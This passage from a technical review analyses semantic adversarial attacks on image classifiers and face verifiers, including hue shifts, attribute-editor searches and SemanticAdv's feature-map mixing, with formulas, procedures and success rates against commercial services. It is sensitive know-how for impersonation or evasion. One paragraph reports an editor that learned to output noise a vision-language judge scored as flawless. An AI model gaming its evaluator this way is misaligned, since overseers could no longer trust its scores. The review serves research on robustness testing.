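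In the rugby case, the editor did paint a football, but the model still answered "rugby" and cited the ball's oval shape. Tang and colleagues described this kind of error, in which the answer stays the same after the picture changes. An unchanged answer isn't always wrong, since a car without headlights is still recognisable by its tyres and windscreen. Ding and colleagues therefore give a point only if both the answer and the explanation fit the edited picture. On 300 image-question pairs, the six models they tested averaged between 0.44 and 0.60 points per edit, with Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring highest.

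### Entanglement

Attributes are entangled when changing one also changes others. In CelebA, blond hair often occurs with heavy makeup and the female label. Bender and colleagues note that moving a code straight towards the "blond" side of a hair-colour classifier therefore tends to change all three.

Suppose v₁ is the direction for blond hair and v₂ the direction for makeup, both of length 1, and the makeup score of a code z is v₂ · z. Moving a distance δ towards blond hair raises the makeup score by δ(v₁ · v₂). If the cosine of the angle between the directions is 0.3, each step towards blond hair includes 0.3 of a step towards makeup. When Bender and colleagues have labels, they choose directions at right angles, so v₁ · v₂ is zero. This separates the attributes only in the codes, not necessarily in the decoded pictures. Decoders are highly nonlinear, and Chen and colleagues point out that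 changing a single number in latent space can still affect the whole picture. In their example, an instruction to add glasses also alters the hair and skin.

Editing one attribute should sometimes change others. *Causal-Adapter* includes tests on simple drawings of a pendulum, a light and a shadow, where moving the light must also move the shadow. For faces, its causal graph treats ageing as a cause of baldness, so an edit to age may also remove hair. An attack that permits ageing would need a similar rule to settle whether hair loss is part of the permitted change or a second edit.

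Other side effects come only from correlations in the training photographs. In a basic version of *Causal-Adapter*, adding a beard to a woman also gave her masculine features, and making a person bald changed their skin colour or apparent age. Training that pushed the codes for different attributes apart reduced both problems.

### How often editors fail

Panev and colleagues requested every scene type, season and kind of weather equally often from Google's image generator, Imagen 3, but some appeared more often than others. They then used Imagen 3 to edit pictures towards the rarer values. They measured the imbalance by the standard deviation of the values' frequencies. After the editing, this standard deviation fell by 35.9% to 77.8% for scene type, season and the presence of vehicles, but almost doubled for weather. They suspect that the model can't produce some combinations of attributes.

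These figures describe the whole collection and do not give the share of edits that failed. The failures shown include small cars that remained after an instruction to remove all vehicles, and a sunny scene that did not become cloudy. When the editor made a cloudy scene sunny, it also changed the positions and colours of the cars.

*Causal-Adapter* compares the success rates of its own method and three general-purpose editors on faces from part of CelebA. The first four columns show how often a classifier found the requested value after an edit to that attribute. The last column shows how often the classifier found the expected gender after an edit to the beard.

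| Editor | Age | Gender | Beard | Baldness | Gender after a beard edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 62% | 90% | 92% | 94% | 36% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 34% | 46% | 88% | 76% | 44% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 44% | 68% | 86% | 94% | 50% |
| *Causal-Adapter* | 72% | 100% | 80% | 40% | 48% |

All four editors handled beards well but age less reliably. The last column is harder to interpret because the percentages don't show whether the editors changed the rest of the face along with the beard or the classifier classifies any bearded face as male.

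### When the judge is not independent

A common safeguard is a second classifier, or oracle. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) calculates the share of edited images that both the original model f and the oracle o assign to the target class t:

(1/N) Σₙ 1[f(x′ₙ) = t and o(x′ₙ) = t]

*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) counts any agreement between the model and the oracle, even on a class other than the target, and describes the score as an inexpensive but imperfect substitute for human judgement. The 2021 paper cautions that the score may reflect the oracle more than the model.

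An oracle is useful only if its mistakes differ from the model's. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would pass nearly all of their checks. Their oracle for CelebA was also trained on the same labels that define their edit directions, which favours their method. They looked for an independent oracle but found none reliable enough.

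For attacks, this bias can exaggerate unintended changes or hide a failed edit. In the example of the woman labelled "male" once she has glasses, a researcher might use a second gender classifier to check whether the editor also altered her face. If that classifier was trained on the same photographs, it may also associate glasses with men, and the researcher would blame the editor for the classifier's mistake. A related judge can also hide a failed edit by responding to a pixel pattern as if it were glasses, even though nobody can see any. Attacks that make a photograph stop matching its subject work by lowering the face verifier's identity similarity, so a judge that resembles the verifier will tend to register a changed identity even if people still recognise the person.

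The risk grows when the judge also guides the edit, because the search then selects for whatever raises the judge's score. In the *Causal-Adapter* comparison, an older method tuned against a classifier scored higher on age edits than *Causal-Adapter* (65.4 against 58.5 out of 100), but its pictures contained artefacts that reflected the classifier's biases.

Chen and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they trained an editor using a vision-language model that listed the unintended changes in each picture. When the editor was trained only to shorten this list, it was producing pure noise by about step 170, and the model listed no unintended changes in the noise. Adding a second list, of requested changes that were missing, prevented this. The editor could exploit the model even though the model was accurate on ordinary edits. In the full method, two annotators found visible support for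 553 of the 565 problems it had listed.

Even without such training, the choice of judge affects the result. When Ding and colleagues replaced the language model Qwen3 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.61 to 0.53 on pictures edited by Gemini Image and from 0.60 to 0.54 on those edited by FLUX.2. Changing the editor changed the score by only 0.01. The language model also selects the features to edit, so stricter judging may not explain the whole drop.

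Panev and colleagues used Google models both to edit the pictures and to identify their attributes, so the models may make the same mistakes. They did have people check the 53,885 boxes that two other models, one of them also Google's, had drawn around vehicles in the generated pictures. The checkers accepted 58.5% of the boxes.

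## Attacks that vary only attribute values

When an attribute has a numerical setting, an attacker can search over the settings and use an image editor to generate the pixels. The attacker may have so few numbers to choose that guessing works.

### Shifting hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran's colour attack has only two parameters. It needs no trained editor, because a standard formula converts each pixel's red, green and blue levels into hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, from 0 (red) through green and blue to 1 (red again). Saturation runs from 0 for grey to 1 for the strongest colour. Value measures brightness and is the highest of the red, green and blue levels.

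The attack adds one number, δH, to the hue of every pixel and another, δS, to the saturation of every pixel:

H′ = (H + δH) mod 1

S′ = S + δS, cut off at 0 and 1

V′ = V

A red pixel with RGB levels (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) has hue 0, saturation 0.75 and value 0.8. Shifting the hue by one third turns it green, (0.2, 0.8, 0.2). Lowering the saturation by 0.25 then gives a paler green, (0.4, 0.8, 0.4).

Shifting every pixel by the same amount keeps the shapes intact. Shifting each pixel by a different random amount would also leave value unchanged, but it would cover the picture in visible noise. Hosseini and Poovendran rely on shape bias, a finding from psychology that people name new objects by their shape more than by other features. Value is only a rough measure of brightness. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, but yellow looks much brighter, so a hue shift can still alter the contrast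 within a picture.

The program makes up to 1,000 random tries per image and stops as soon as the model's label changes. On try i, it draws a hue shift from the whole colour wheel and a saturation shift between −i/1000 and i/1000. Starting with small saturation shifts favours natural-looking images, since large shifts turn a picture grey or garish. The program needs only the model's label, so the attack works in the black-box setting.

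The attack's first try changes only the hue, and it fooled the undefended classifier on more than 14% of images. When the attack had to produce a chosen wrong class, it succeeded 35.4% of the time. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so colour shifts could move an average image into about three of them. The attack varies only two numbers, which leaves little room to reach a chosen class. Qiu and colleagues also had little success against face verifiers when they searched over attribute values alone.

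Hosseini and Poovendran also trained a network on randomly recoloured images. It was more accurate under attack than the ordinary network (69.1% against 5.7%) but less accurate on unaltered images (89.9% against 93.6%). They did not ask people to label or rate the recoloured pictures, but Fazlija and colleagues later did.

### Searching the settings of an editor

No simple formula adds eyeglasses to a face. Joshi and colleagues therefore use a trained attribute editor G and search for settings a that make the classifier mislabel the edited image x̃ = G(x, a). Their loss is a version of one by Carlini and Wagner. If y is the original label and F(x̃) the list of class scores, the loss is

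L = max(0, F(x̃)_y − max_{t≠y} F(x̃)_t)

The loss is positive while the original label has the highest score and reaches zero when another class matches that score. The formula printed in the preprint by Joshi and colleagues is zero while the original label still has the highest score, which would leave the search nothing to reduce. The two terms in the formula are probably in the wrong order.

The search repeats four steps:

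1. The editor produces an image from the photograph and the current settings.
2. The classifier scores the image, and the program calculates the loss.
3. Backpropagation, which works backwards through the classifier and then the editor, gives the effect of each setting on the loss.
4. An optimiser called Adam adjusts the settings to lower the loss. The internal parameters of the editor and the classifier stay fixed.

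For setting j, the third step calculates

∂L/∂aⱼ = Σₚ (∂L/∂x̃ₚ) · (∂x̃ₚ/∂aⱼ)

The gradient of the loss with respect to an attribute setting is a sum over all 196,608 values of a 256 by 256 colour image. Each term multiplies the effect of a pixel value on the loss by the effect of the setting on that pixel value. A pixel attack needs only the first factor and can move each value in whichever direction raises the loss. When only the setting can vary, the editor determines how all the values change together, so many changes that raise the loss are cancelled by others that lower it.

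Most of the experiments use Fader Networks, editors with an encoder and a decoder. During training, another network learns to predict the attribute from the encoder's code, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The code then contains little information about an attribute such as eyeglasses, so the decoder has to rely on the number it receives for that attribute. Joshi and colleagues let these numbers range from −3 to 3. The ends of that range specify much more or less of an attribute than CelebA's yes-or-no labels did in training.

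Joshi and colleagues arranged these editors in three ways. To change a single attribute, they used existing networks. To change several at once, they trained larger networks on three attributes each, which was difficult because facial attributes are entangled and training often collapsed. They also built cascades, in which one single-attribute editor passes its output to the next and the program searches all the settings together. Cascades avoid the difficult training but produce blurrier faces, because every editor adds reconstruction error.

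They also used AttGAN, an editor trained with an attribute classifier that checks whether each requested change is present. The version they used controls 13 attributes, and they let the attacker change five or six of them, with settings between −1 and 1. AttGAN produced sharper pictures than the Fader Networks did.

### Results on 500 faces

The main target was a gender classifier with 99.7% accuracy, though the appendix gives 95.6%. Joshi and colleagues attacked it with 500 random portraits from the CelebA test set. For comparison, they drew ten random settings for each face and kept the one with the highest classification loss, a worst-of-10 method from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. Lower accuracy in the table means a stronger attack.

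| Editor | Attributes the attacker can change | Accuracy after gradient search | Accuracy after ten random tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Fader Network | Eyeglasses | 52% | 89% |
| Single Fader Network | Age | 35% | 96% |
| Single Fader Network | Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Three-attribute Fader Network | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 89% |
| Three-attribute Fader Network | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
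| Three-attribute Fader Network | Eyeglasses, age, smiling | 3% | 87% |
| Cascade | Eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18% | 55.6% |
| Cascade | Age, nose shape, eye shape | 20% | 93% |
| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Changing a single attribute fooled the classifier on about half the faces when the attribute was eyeglasses and on 86% when it was nose shape. When one network controlled three attributes, the attack failed on only 1% to 3% of faces. The appendix reports similar results for a classifier that sorts faces by age. Its accuracy fell to 48–70% with one attribute and to 7–28% with three.

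### When guessing beats the gradient

An editor alters a face slightly even when the attribute settings stay the same, and this reconstruction error alone might fool a classifier. Joshi and colleagues conclude that it rarely does, because the classifier labels most randomly edited faces correctly. This is convincing for the single Fader Networks, since every randomly edited face contains the error and the classifier still gets 89% to 96% of faces right on the worst of ten tries. However, random tries can miss unusual settings at which the editor produces artefacts, and a gradient search may find them.

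With AttGAN and five attributes, ten random tries fooled the classifier on 67.2% of faces, while the gradient search fooled it on 29.6%. At least 37.6% of the faces therefore had settings that fooled the classifier but that the gradient search missed. Reconstruction error alone can't explain these cases, because a gradient search starting from the original settings would have succeeded immediately. The cause could be the attribute itself or damage that the editor does only when making a large change.

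Passing the 500 faces through AttGAN with their original settings would show how much of the error comes from reconstruction alone, but the published tables don't include this control. The same control would be just as useful for the cascade of eyeglasses, age and nose shape. Ten random tries lowered that cascade's accuracy to 55.6%, a much larger drop than in the other cascade, so the accumulated errors of the three editors may have caused some of the mistakes.

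The two AttGAN rows give more evidence that the search is weak. An attacker with six attributes can leave the sixth, eyebrows, unchanged, so the best six-attribute attack must be at least as strong as the best five-attribute one. Yet ten random tries lowered accuracy to 32.8% with five attributes, while neither method got below 39.4% with six. Under gradient search, accuracy fell from 70.4% with five attributes to 39.4% with six. Joshi and colleagues attribute this fall to the sixth attribute, but at least part of it must come from the search failing less often.

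A gradient search over attribute values may stop at a nearby peak in the loss that isn't high enough to change the label. Engstrom and colleagues let an attacker rotate CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to three pixels in each direction. A gradient search of 200 steps lowered classifier accuracy from 92.62% to 62.69%, while the worst of ten random choices lowered it to 20.13% and trying all 775 combinations on a grid lowered it to 2.80%. Their plots of the loss against rotation and shift show many small peaks where a gradient search can get stuck. Searches over individual pixel values rarely have this problem.

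Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, found the same weakness in a system that calculates an aircraft's position from pictures of a runway. When they varied rotation and contrast together, a gradient attack did worse than random sampling. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and moderate contrast changes, the median error found by the gradient attack levelled off at about 500 metres. The median passed 1,000 metres within two seconds with a method that divides the range of settings into boxes and keeps subdividing those that might contain the worst case.

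Exhaustive search becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. A grid with 31 values per attribute has 29,791 combinations for three attributes and almost 900 million for six. Gradients can still guide the search, and *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) uses them to search over hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. But a failed gradient search does not show that a model is safe. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, advises trying random search as well. If random search succeeds where other attacks failed, those attacks can be improved.

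This also weakens Joshi and colleagues' suggestion that networks tolerate large changes in attributes. They based it on some edited faces that the classifier still labelled correctly despite severe artefacts. The search may instead have got stuck at settings that damaged the picture without changing the label.

### The comparison with pixel attacks

Joshi and colleagues also compared their attack with pixel attacks, which they gave an ℓ∞ budget of 1.74, the largest change their multi-attribute attacks had made to any pixel value. The classifier's accuracy was 91.6% under the fast gradient sign method, 26.2% under projected gradient descent, and 0% under the attack of Carlini and Wagner. They report that their attribute attacks outperformed the first two, with the best reducing accuracy to 14% using one attribute and 1% using three.

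The pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 1.74 is 87% of the full range. An attacker with that budget could submit a blend of 87% of someone else's portrait and 13% of the original, because no pixel value would change by more than 0.87 × 2 = 1.74. If the original showed a woman and the other portrait a man, most people would probably label the blend "male", and a classifier that gave the same label would be correct.

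*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that no classifier can do better than guessing once the budget reaches half the range, because an attacker can then turn every picture the same solid grey. With two classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the 91.6% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method is a sign of a very weak attack. The method takes a single step based on the gradient at the original image, which is a poor guide so far from that image. The same paper warns that the method was not designed to be a strong attack.

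Projected gradient descent did better than guessing, but it was poorly run. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on all 500 faces within the same budget, so a successful image existed for each of the 131 faces on which projected gradient descent failed. Such failures usually mean too few steps or a badly chosen step size. The standard check is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises. The 26.2% failure rate is therefore not evidence that attribute attacks are stronger than a well-run pixel attack.

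Joshi and colleagues also searched over rotations and shifts of the whole image, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 41%. That is between the results for eyeglasses and age, so moving the image lowered accuracy about as much as changing one of those attributes.

### The effect of the number of attributes

The paper's analysis section describes single-attribute attacks as "more powerful than multi-attribute attacks", but its results show the opposite. Accuracy was 14% to 52% after single-attribute attacks and 1% to 3% after attacks with three attributes in one network. The wording is almost certainly a slip, because the paper's next sentence explains why more freedom should help the attacker.

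The effect of each extra attribute is harder to determine. Varying eyeglasses alone left accuracy at 52%, varying age alone left it at 35%, and varying both along with smiling left it at 3%. But the three-attribute editor was a different, larger network, which may partly explain the drop. Accuracy was also higher after the cascade of eyeglasses, age and nose shape (18%) than after nose shape alone (14%), possibly because of extra blur or a failed search.

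Joshi and colleagues built a simple artificial task so that they could control the number of adjustable dimensions directly. They took one image of each digit from 0 to 9, reduced it to 10 by 10 pixels and added random noise to make 500 samples. A small network learned to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 99.6% test accuracy. Its accuracy under attack fell as the number of adjustable dimensions rose towards 50. Attacks that added fixed patterns to the image did more harm than attacks that only strengthened or weakened patterns already in it. The second kind is closer to how an editor works.

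They also proved an upper bound for a still simpler case, where a linear classifier separates two classes with scattered examples. The classifier multiplies the d pixel values of an image by a list of weights ŵ, scaled so that its length is 1, and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. For images of the positive class, the average score is the margin m, and random noise spreads the scores around it with a standard deviation of σ. (The negative class is a mirror image.)

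The attacker can add k fixed patterns to the image, one per attribute, as long as no pixel value changes by more than ε. Suppose this can lower the score by at most r. Only images whose score was already r or less are then at risk. The probability of such a low score gives a bound on the error rate β:

β ≤ exp(−(m − r)² / 2σ²), as long as r ≤ m

Joshi and colleagues put the largest possible fall at r = kc. If the columns of U are the k patterns, then

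c = ‖U‖_{∞,1} · ‖ŵᵀU‖_∞ · ε

Here ‖ŵᵀU‖_∞ measures how strongly the classifier responds to the pattern that affects it most, and ‖U‖_{∞,1} is the largest attribute movement, summed over all k, that can accompany a pixel change of size 1.

With a margin of 4, σ = 1 and c = 0.5, the bound rises quickly:

| Attributes (k) | m − kc | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.011 |
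| 4 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

With eight attributes, the bound is 1, so it doesn't rule out any error rate. The bounds for fewer attributes are also loose, since even an attacker who could always lower the score by the full kc would cause an error rate of only about 0.0013 with two attributes and 0.16 with six.

The table keeps c at 0.5, but c would change too with a real editor. A new attribute may affect the classifier more than the existing ones do, and retraining an editor to handle it can change the effect of the old settings. The patterns also differ from face to face because glasses have to fit the head, whereas U is the same for every image.

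Joshi and colleagues compare their bound with one from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for an attacker who can change every pixel separately. They say their bound has √k where the earlier one has √d, which would be a large reduction when an image has thousands of pixels (d) and the attacker can change only a few attributes (k). But the formula in the main paper contains k, not √k. The theorem in the appendix has √k, but its proof ends with k. In the example with six attributes, using √k would lower the bound from 0.61 to 0.02.

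The √d in the earlier result comes from summing the absolute values of the classifier's d weights, which gives at most √d when the weight vector has Euclidean length 1. By the same argument, the absolute values of the k entries of ŵᵀU sum to at most √k times that vector's length. Joshi and colleagues use the vector's largest absolute entry instead of its length, and the sum can be as large as k times that entry, so the proof supports a factor of k rather than √k.

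The proof doesn't need either factor. It first shows that the movements of all k attributes add up to at most ‖U‖_{∞,1} · ε, then loosens this into a separate limit for each attribute. Keeping the limit on the total gives r = c, so the number of attributes matters only through its effect on c.

The number of pixels can still matter, because ‖U‖_{∞,1} can depend on it. Suppose the only attribute is brightness, which changes all d pixel values equally. Its pattern has 1/√d in every position, so ‖U‖_{∞,1} is √d. If the classifier's weights follow the same pattern, an attacker who changes only brightness can lower the score by ε√d, the same amount as an attacker who can change every pixel separately.

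## Attacks that search inside an attribute edit

An attribute setting gives an attacker a single number to vary. But an attribute editor calculates hundreds of thousands of intermediate values on the way from a photograph to an edited picture, and an attacker can search among those instead. Qiu and colleagues do this in SemanticAdv, their attack on face verifiers. (Fazlija and colleagues use the same name for the hue and saturation attack of Hosseini and Poovendran, which works differently.)

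### How SemanticAdv works

The editor is StarGAN, a conditional GAN that takes a portrait and a list of yes-or-no attributes. Here x is the portrait, c is the list of its own attributes, and c_new is the same list with one entry changed, such as blonde hair switched from "no" to "yes". StarGAN's encoder turns the portrait and the list into a feature map, a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. The decoder turns the feature map into a picture.

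The output target is a photograph x_tgt of the person to impersonate. The attack then runs as follows:

1. StarGAN makes the edited portrait G(x, c_new), which should show the same person with blonde hair.
2. The program takes two feature maps from inside StarGAN, f for the original attributes and f_new for the new ones.
3. It mixes them into a third map, f* = β ⊙ f + (1 − β) ⊙ f_new. The tensor β holds a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every position in every channel, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.
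4. The decoder turns f* into a picture x*, and the verifier measures its distance from x_tgt.
5. An optimiser adjusts β to lower a loss, and the program returns to step 3, up to 500 times.

The loss has two terms:

L = max(κ, Φ(x*, x_tgt)) + λ · L_smooth(β)

Φ is the distance between the embeddings of the two faces, and κ is the distance that the attacker wants to reach, usually the verifier's threshold. Once Φ falls below κ, the first term stays constant and the search can only make β smoother. The second term adds up the squared differences between neighbouring weights, with h for the row and w for the column:

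L_smooth = Σ ‖β_{h+1,w} − β_{h,w}‖² + Σ ‖β_{h,w+1} − β_{h,w}‖²

This penalty favours patches of similar weights over speckle, and λ sets how much it counts.

Here is the mixing for a made-up feature map with one channel and four positions:

| Position | Original (f) | Edited (f_new) | Weight (β) | Mixed (f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Top right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
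| Bottom left | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Bottom right | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |

The bottom left keeps the original value, the bottom right takes the edited value, and the top left moves three quarters of the way to the edited value. At the top right the two maps have the same value, so the weight has no effect. The smoothness penalty for these weights is about 1.66, mostly because the two bottom weights differ so much. It would be zero if all four weights were equal.

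To reduce StarGAN's reconstruction error, the program first looks for a slightly different input x′ that makes G(x′, c) as close as possible to x, then encodes x′ instead of x.

### One number or 401,408

Qiu and colleagues compared this with the simpler method of mixing the attribute lists:

c* = αc + (1 − α)c_new

The attacker then searches over α, a single number between 0 and 1, and StarGAN produces the picture from x and c*. Qiu and colleagues tested both methods on portraits of 1,280 people from CelebA. The table gives success rates against one verifier at two false positive rates, with feature maps from five places in StarGAN. The feature map sizes come from their supplement.

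| What the attack mixes | Numbers to search | Success at 0.1% | Success at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute values | 1 | 0.08% | 0% |
| First feature map after the encoder's last reduction in size | 401,408 | 99.38% | 59.53% |
| Second feature map after it | 401,408 | 100% | 98.44% |
| Last feature map before the decoder enlarges the picture | 401,408 | 100% | 99.45% |
| Feature map after the first enlargement | 802,816 | 100% | 97.58% |
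| Feature map after the second enlargement | 1,605,632 | 99.69% | 73.52% |

A success rate of 0.08% is one face in 1,280. On the three other verifiers, mixing attribute values succeeded in 0.16% to 0.31% of attempts. On each of the four verifiers, the plain edits had the same success rate as the mixed ones, so searching over α did not improve the attack.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater freedom of the feature map. Varying α moves the picture along a single path from the original portrait to the edited one. Both ends should show the same person, so the path would pass close to a particular stranger only by chance. Varying β lets the attacker move each intermediate value separately. Suppose that moving each of four values slightly towards the edit changes the distance to the target by −3, +2, −1 and +2 thousandths. Moving all four together leaves the distance unchanged,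 while moving only the first and third lowers it by 4 thousandths. The same kind of cancellation weakens a gradient search over attribute settings.

The attack involves choosing more numbers than a pixel attack does. In their main experiments, Qiu and colleagues use the last map before enlargement, which has more than ten times as many weights as a portrait of this size has pixel values. Each mixed value must still lie between its original and edited values, and the decoder has to turn the result into a face. But although the attack starts from a change of hair colour, most of the possible mixtures don't correspond to any shade between black and blonde.

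The number of weights can't fully explain the success rates. Three of the feature maps are the same size, yet their success rates at the stricter threshold range from 59.53% to 99.45%, and the largest map does worse than two of these three. A map's position in the network also seems to matter. Mixing a very late map may be close to blending two finished pictures, since the decoder has little processing left to do.

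The 0.08% also reflects a hard task, because the attacker had to match one particular person by changing one attribute at a time, keeping its setting between the ordinary "yes" and "no" values. Joshi and colleagues let the settings run well outside that range, and their gender classifier had only two possible outputs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that searching attribute values may also explain the blur and artefacts in those images, but the two attacks used different editors.

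### Seventeen tries and the differences between attributes

The headline figures for SemanticAdv count a success if any of its 17 edited images fools the verifier, while the pixel attack of Carlini and Wagner gets one image. Qiu and colleagues also report how often an average attribute succeeds, and how often all 17 do:

| Verifier | Any of 17, at 0.01% | Average attribute | All 17 | Pixel attack, one image |
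|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax loss | 100% | 83.53% | 33.59% | 100% |
| ResNet-101, softmax loss | 100% | 76.64% | 19.84% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, cosine loss | 100% | 95.57% | 67.03% | 100% |
| ResNet-101, cosine loss | 100% | 91.13% | 48.67% | 100% |

ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are standard networks with 50 and 101 layers, and the loss is the formula that guided their training. With full access to the verifier, SemanticAdv may need several tries to match what the pixel attack achieves in one. At the looser threshold of 0.1%, the choice of attribute hardly matters, because editing the average attribute succeeds at least 98.98% of the time.

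At the stricter threshold, edits that open the mouth slightly or arch the eyebrows succeed less than half the time on some verifiers. The success rate falls much less for edits that make the skin pale or add eyeglasses. Qiu and colleagues find that changes to colour or to the whole face generally work better than changes to local shapes such as the mouth or earrings.

Another possible explanation for the higher success rate with pale skin is that this edit gives SemanticAdv more values to adjust. The attack can change a value only where the original and edited feature maps differ. Pale skin probably changes the map across most of the face, and an open mouth changes it mainly around the mouth. Comparing attributes whose edits change the feature map by the same amount would help separate the two explanations.

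### Transfer to other verifiers

To test transfer, Qiu and colleagues ran images that had fooled one verifier through the others. In the comparison below, the attacker attacked the ResNet-101 trained with softmax loss and aimed for its 0.01% threshold, but the other verifiers applied their looser 0.1% thresholds.

| Verifier shown the image | SemanticAdv | Pixel attack | Attribute edit followed by pixel attack |
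|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax loss | 86.2% | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50, cosine loss | 83.7% | 57.9% | 57.0% |
| ResNet-101, cosine loss | 88.8% | 61.7% | 69.5% |

The last column shows results for a new hairstyle with ordinary pixel noise added, as a test of whether SemanticAdv is just that combination. SemanticAdv transfers better in all three cases.

When the attacker aimed only for the 0.1% threshold, SemanticAdv's transfer rates fell sharply, to between 10.8% and 23.6%, but stayed above those of the pixel attack. When both the attacker and the other verifiers used the 0.01% threshold, only 0.5% of the images fooled the smaller softmax-trained network and none fooled the other two.

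The comparison favors SemanticAdv because only the pixel attack includes a penalty for moving away from the original pixel values, which pushes it toward the smallest change that works. Larger changes often transfer better, so part of the gap may come from the size of the change rather than its link to an attribute.

### The commercial services of 2020

In tests published in 2020, Qiu and colleagues submitted images to two commercial face-verification services whose models they could not access. They made the images using their own ResNet-101 and aimed for a distance of 0.30, half the threshold for a 0.01% false positive rate. The table gives the share of pairs that each service accepted as the same person at a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%. MI-FGSM and M-DI²-FGSM are pixel attacks designed to transfer between models, used here with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

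| Image submitted | One service | The other service |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 2.04% | 0.50% |
| Pixel attack of Carlini and Wagner | 37.24% | 18.00% |
| Attribute edit followed by that pixel attack | 47.45% | 20.00% |
| MI-FGSM | 53.89% | 29.50% |
| M-DI²-FGSM | 56.12% | 30.00% |
| SemanticAdv | 67.69% | 36.50% |

SemanticAdv had the highest success rate on both services, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 200 pairs per service. At the stricter threshold on the second service, SemanticAdv succeeded on 19.5% of pairs and M-DI²-FGSM on 18.0%, a difference of about three pairs.

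The 17 attributes could also inflate the result. If each edited image had a 5% chance of fooling a service and these chances were independent, at least one of 17 would succeed 58% of the time. Images of the same face tend to succeed or fail together, so the real gain would be smaller. Qiu and colleagues do not say how many edited versions of each portrait they submitted to the services.

In the first row, one service matched 2.04% of unaltered pairs of different people, about 20 times its nominal rate. That is only about four pairs, but it suggests that the threshold was loose for these photographs, which would have helped every attack in the table. The services may have changed their models in the years since, so the figures are not a guide to how they perform now.

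*Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) proposes predicting which attributes are most significant for each face and changing those. It criticises earlier attacks for changing a single attribute without regard to the face.

Newer attacks on faces often drop the list of attributes. BoundStyle, the attack in *StyleAT*, finds the latent code l from which the generator StyleGAN3 reproduces a portrait, then searches for a change δ to that code. It minimises the similarity between the resulting face and an enrolled photograph of the same person, while keeping ‖δ‖2 below a limit. This brings back a norm budget, now on the latent code instead of the pixels, so the attacker controls how far the code may move but not which attribute changes.

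### Face landmarks and street scenes

Qiu and colleagues also attacked a model that marks 68 landmarks on a face, such as the corners of the eyes. In one task, the goal was to make the model rotate the eye landmarks by 90 degrees. They measured the average distance between the model's landmarks and the target positions as a percentage of face size. Adding eyeglasses reduced this distance from 28.04% to 8.58%, while changing the eyebrows reduced it only to 23.42%. Pale skin again worked well, at 10.72%.

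In the other task, the attacker tried to push all the landmarks out of a central box. Qiu and colleagues report a figure that fell from 45.98% to 7.51% with eyeglasses, and they treat lower as better for the attacker. The figure is probably the share of landmarks still inside the box, although their formula counts the landmarks outside it, and a successful attack would increase that count.

For street scenes, the attacker uses a layout map instead of an attribute list. The attacker adds a car to the map and mixes feature maps with 1,024 channels on a 16 by 16 grid, which gives 262,144 weights. In one example, a pedestrian disappeared next to an added car, and in another, the model labels a cyclist as a pedestrian.

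The reported success rate, 83.8%, is the share of pixels that receive the label in the attacker's target map. It is a poor measure of how often the attack hides a person. If the target map differs from the correct one only where a pedestrian stands, and the pedestrian covers 5% of the image, a model that labels every pixel correctly already matches 95% of the target map.

### Recolouring a photograph

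cAdv, the colour attack of Bhattad and colleagues, also searches inside an editing process, but on ordinary photographs of objects. It uses a network that colours black-and-white pictures. The network receives the lightness of each pixel, a few colour hints (for example, red at one spot) and a mask marking their locations, and it fills in the remaining colours.

The attacker removes the colour from a photograph and searches for hints H and a mask M that make the recoloured picture fool a classifier F:

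minimise −log F(N(L, H, M))_t over H and M

Here L is the lightness, N is the colouring network and t is the target class. The loss is about 4.6 when the classifier gives the target class a score of 0.01, and about 0.1 when the score is 0.9. The parameters of the colouring network and the classifier stay fixed. The search stops once the classifier chooses the target class and its confidence has stabilised.

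The hints and mask together provide three numbers per pixel, as many as a pixel attack has, but the colouring network learned from real photographs to spread colours smoothly and stop at the edges of objects. When Bhattad and colleagues adjusted the network's own parameters instead of the hints and mask, it no longer did this. With tench, a fish, as the target, a photograph of a car came out with a blue road. Pictures with "golf cart" as the target turned green, probably because photographs of golf carts usually contain grass.

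Some objects can be almost any colour, and others can't. An umbrella may be red or yellow, but a purple road looks wrong. cAdv estimates this in four steps:

1. It groups the photograph's pixels into eight clusters by colour.
2. For each pixel, the colouring network gives a probability to every possible colour. The program calculates the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when the network is sure of the colour.
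3. It averages the entropy over each cluster.
4. It takes 50 hints with the true colours from the clusters with the lowest averages, usually the lowest four, and starts the search from there.

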